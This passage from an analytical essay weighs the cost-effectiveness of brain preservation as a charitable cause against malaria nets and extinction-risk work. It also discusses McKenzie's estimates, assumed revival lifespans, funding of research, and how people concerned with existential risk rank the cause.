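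Each probability in such a chain has to be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, but survey medians usually aren't. The neuroscientists' medians, for example, were 41% for decoding some memories and 40% for an emulation that reproduced them. An emulation cannot reproduce memories that the brain has lost, so the 40% already includes doubt about whether the information survives, and multiplying the two medians to get 16% counts that doubt twice.

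Multiplying the average estimates for each step is misleading even when the steps do follow one another. If half of a group of experts give each of two steps a 10% chance and the other half give each step 75%, the average for each step is 42.5%, and multiplying the averages gives 18%. But the pessimists put the whole chain at 1% and the optimists put it at 56%, which averages 29%. Researchers would have to ask each expert about the whole chain to find out what they believe.

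### How long a revived person would live

In *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death*, McKenzie proposed preservation as a cause for charitable donors. He assumed a cost of $10,000, a 1% chance of revival and 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) for anyone revived. On those assumptions, $10,000 buys an expected 100 QALYs, or $100 per QALY. He compared this with a 2016 estimate for malaria nets, which was also $100 per QALY ($3,500 for 35 QALYs).

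McKenzie used the 1% chance as an example, and wrote that after years of study he had "no idea" how other people arrived at their estimates. His price is also out of date for most buyers. With the same chance and length of life, preservation would cost $360 per QALY at Sparks's lowest current price and $2,500 at Nectome's list price.

The assumed length of life has a much greater effect on the result than the price:

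| Healthy life after revival | At $80,000 per revival | At $600,000 per revival | At $1 million per revival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | $2,000 a year | $15,000 a year | $25,000 a year |
| 1,000 years | $80 a year | $600 a year | $1,000 a year |
| 10,000 years | $8 a year | $60 a year | $100 a year |

Assuming that revived people live 10,000 years instead of 40 makes preservation look 250 times better value, the same effect as raising the chance of revival from 0.1% to 25%. Malaria nets are far better value if revived people live ordinary lifespans, but if they live many thousands of years, the comparison can support almost any conclusion, depending on the number assumed.

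The comparison is also inconsistent because it gives the extra millennia only to preserved people. If medicine can keep a revived person alive for 10,000 years, it could do the same for a child saved from malaria who lives long enough to receive it. Suppose the child has a 10% chance of receiving it. The nets then provide another 1,000 years on average, and their cost falls from $100 to about $3.40 per year of life. McKenzie's preservation still costs $100 per year of life. To match the nets at the same $10,000 price, it would need a nearly 30% chance of revival.

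The replaceability objection would weaken the case further. Any comfort that preservation gives people today would count in its favour, but nobody has measured it.

### The cheapest version

In 2024 McKenzie made a second estimate, for a brain fixed by immersion and kept in fluid. By then he worked for the Oregon provider now called Sparks, so he had a stake in the result. This time he counted lives instead of years:

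| Item | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Removing and fixing the brain | $1,000 |
| Long-term storage | $300 |
| A fund to pay for revival | $200 |
| Total | $1,500 |

McKenzie compared this with an estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that about $3,000 spent on antimalarial medicine saves one life in places where malaria is seasonal. Preservation would match that if it had a 50% chance of success. At 10% it would cost $15,000 per life, and at 1% it would cost $150,000. He considered chances from 0.01% to 75% and did not choose between them. If the cost of saving a life from malaria has since risen to $5,000, preservation would need a 30% chance of success to match it.

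Most of McKenzie's cost estimates are believable. Brain banks already fix brains cheaply, and the one at the University of Geneva has stored more than 10,000 in fluid, many for decades. His figure of $200 for revival is much harder to accept. Invested at 3% a year above inflation, $200 would grow to about $3,800 in a century, whereas current estimates for mapping one human brain are in the tens of billions of dollars. McKenzie points to genome sequencing, which once seemed inconceivable and now costs about $200. The cost of revival might fall in the same way, but if it remained high, most people in storage would depend on the generosity of others.

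A 50% chance is also hard to defend for the cheap method, because nobody has shown that immersion preserves the wiring deep in a brain well enough to trace it. American doctors gave about half that chance to a brain in excellent condition.

The comparison also depends on the ages of the people saved, which a count of lives leaves out. Malaria mostly kills young children, while most people who choose preservation will be old. Some philosophers think that extending a life matters less after about age 60, because the person has already had a fairly complete life. Others would reply that a healthy person with centuries left to live has as much to lose at 80 as in childhood.

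### Preservation and extinction

A reply to McKenzie's 2022 essay compared preservation with work to prevent human extinction. About 8 billion people would be alive if a catastrophe happened soon, so cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If that reduction cost between $100 million and $1 billion, each life saved would cost $125 to $1,250.

McKenzie basically agreed. He wrote that if someone can identify a way to reduce the risk by that much for that money, it would be a better use of additional funds than paying for preservation for its direct effects.

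The comparison is especially damaging to the case for brain preservation because it counts only people alive today. This person-affecting view is the one most favorable to preservation. Anyone who also counts future generations has a far stronger reason to prevent extinction.

The reply's weak point is its estimate of what it costs to reduce the risk, which nobody can measure. A research grant might reduce the risk by much less than its supporters hope, or increase it by speeding up a dangerous technology. Still, the estimate leaves a lot of room for error. Work on preventing extinction would cost as much per life as McKenzie's cheap preservation at a 10% chance of revival if $1 billion reduced the risk by only about 0.0008 percentage points, a twelfth of what the reply assumed. It would cost $80,000 per life if the reduction were about one 64th of what the reply assumed.

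The reply also assumes that people who escape extinction would live as long as people who are revived. That is plausible if the danger comes from superintelligence, because an AI that didn't kill everyone might cure ageing. But after a narrowly avoided pandemic, most survivors would probably have ordinary lifespans. Some measures, such as refuges, are meant to save humanity even if almost everyone alive dies, so they would rank poorly if only present lives were counted.

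Preservation and extinction work partly support each other, since nobody can revive preserved people after civilisation has gone. Let *S* be the chance that civilisation survives, *N* the number of people alive, *P* the number in storage and *q* each stored person's chance of revival if civilisation survives. The expected number of people saved is

*S*(*N* + *qP*)

If *S* rises from 80% to 90%, each preservation becomes an eighth more valuable. Preservation adds little to the value of preventing extinction in return. Fortune reports that around 500 people are in cryonic storage, too few to affect that value. Even if everyone who died over the next decade went into storage with a 25% chance of revival, preventing extinction would become only about 2% more valuable. A donor who cares about both causes therefore has reason to fund safety first.

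### Research, law and scale

Paying for individual preservations is probably not the best way to spend money on preservation. The $100,000 a donor put up for the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes would have covered less than half of Nectome's list price for one preservation. Song says the prize money inspired her method and led to millions of dollars of investment in better methods.

That was an unusual success. The value of research also depends on how many people eventually use the results. Suppose a $10 million programme raises the chance of revival by one percentage point. If 100,000 people later use the results, the programme adds 1,000 expected revivals at $10,000 each. If only 50 people a year use them for 50 years, it adds 25 at $400,000 each. Current use is closer to the second case. McKenzie noted in 2022 that around 6% of people in one survey had decided on cryopreservation,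 which he extrapolated to 10,000 people a day. The actual number is about one a week.

Research that tests preservation also has the advantage that even a bad result is useful. If well-preserved brains turned out not to hold readable memories, dying people could spend their money on something else. Donors would learn more from decoding a memory from a preserved animal brain, or from checking randomly chosen tissue from people who died in realistic conditions, than from storing another few dozen bodies. Such work has little other funding. McKenzie estimated in 2022 that fewer than ten people researched preservation full time, and two senior scientists told him that government agencies would not fund a programme. The scientists may have been too pessimistic, since Nectome's early funding included some federal grants.

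Changing the law could help many people without a separate cost for each person. Oregon could let doctors inject life-ending drugs, and other places could let people refuse an autopsy in advance. But campaigns to change the law often fail, and this one would face opponents of assisted dying and people who think preservation is a fraud.

A commenter on McKenzie's essay thought he had overlooked scale, because most of the cost of cryonics comes from running organisations with few customers. By Harms's figures for Nectome, each client has to contribute about $168,000 to fixed costs if there are 11 clients a year. With 1,000 clients and the same fixed costs, each would contribute less than $2,000. The total per client would fall to about $82,000, or $328,000 per expected revival at a 25% chance. Growth alone would therefore leave preservation about a hundred times as expensive as saving a life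 from malaria, so the procedure itself would also have to become much cheaper.

Donors could also value preservation for its effect on the pace of AI. A small change in extinction risk would matter far more than the revivals themselves, but there is no good evidence that preservation would affect that risk.

### How people concerned with existential risk rank it

The clearest financial support has come through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which grew out of Jaan Tallinn's philanthropy. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Song reports that Nectome has received a $550,000 investment that Andrew Critch recommended after the witnessed rat test. She also says the fund recommended $34 million of grants in 2025, including some to several groups working on AI risk. The Nectome investment equals about 1.6% of that sum. Each of the fund's recommenders has a separate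 budget and wide discretion, so the investment is better evidence of Critch's opinion than of the fund's.

80,000 Hours does not rate brain preservation, but it now lists whole-brain emulation as "sometimes recommended", meaning it would like more people to work on the subject but thinks they might do more good on its top priorities. It is fairly confident that research on how to govern emulation could be important, but unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good.

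In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, held a contest to find new causes. In her entry, Song argued that a reliable preservation programme could exist within five years, given money and political support. Open Philanthropy had told her earlier that it found the idea interesting but lacked the specialists to evaluate it. She suggested bringing neuroscientists, biochemists, information theorists and doctors together to discuss the idea. A meeting would have been an inexpensive way to find out where they disagreed. Song was sure they would come to agree with her, but the later surveys suggest they would not. There is no sign that a grant for preservation followed.

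There also seems to be no survey of how people who work on existential risk rank preservation. Of six discussed here (Bostrom, Critch, Greenblatt, Harms, Soares and Yudkowsky), none has called it a top priority, but Harms, Soares and Yudkowsky recommend it, and Critch recommended the investment. Bostrom and Greenblatt appear to see only a small role for it in decisions about AI. McKenzie makes the strongest claim for preservation as a cause, calling it one of the best areas for people who want to help others, but he works on it himself.

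Harms is probably typical of the supporters. He says he does not intend to leave his job in AI alignment to work for Nectome, and he defends preservation as one part of a varied set of good works. At $3,000 a life, the $40,000 he spent on two discount cards could have prevented about 13 deaths from malaria. He does not claim that the cards were the best use of charitable money.
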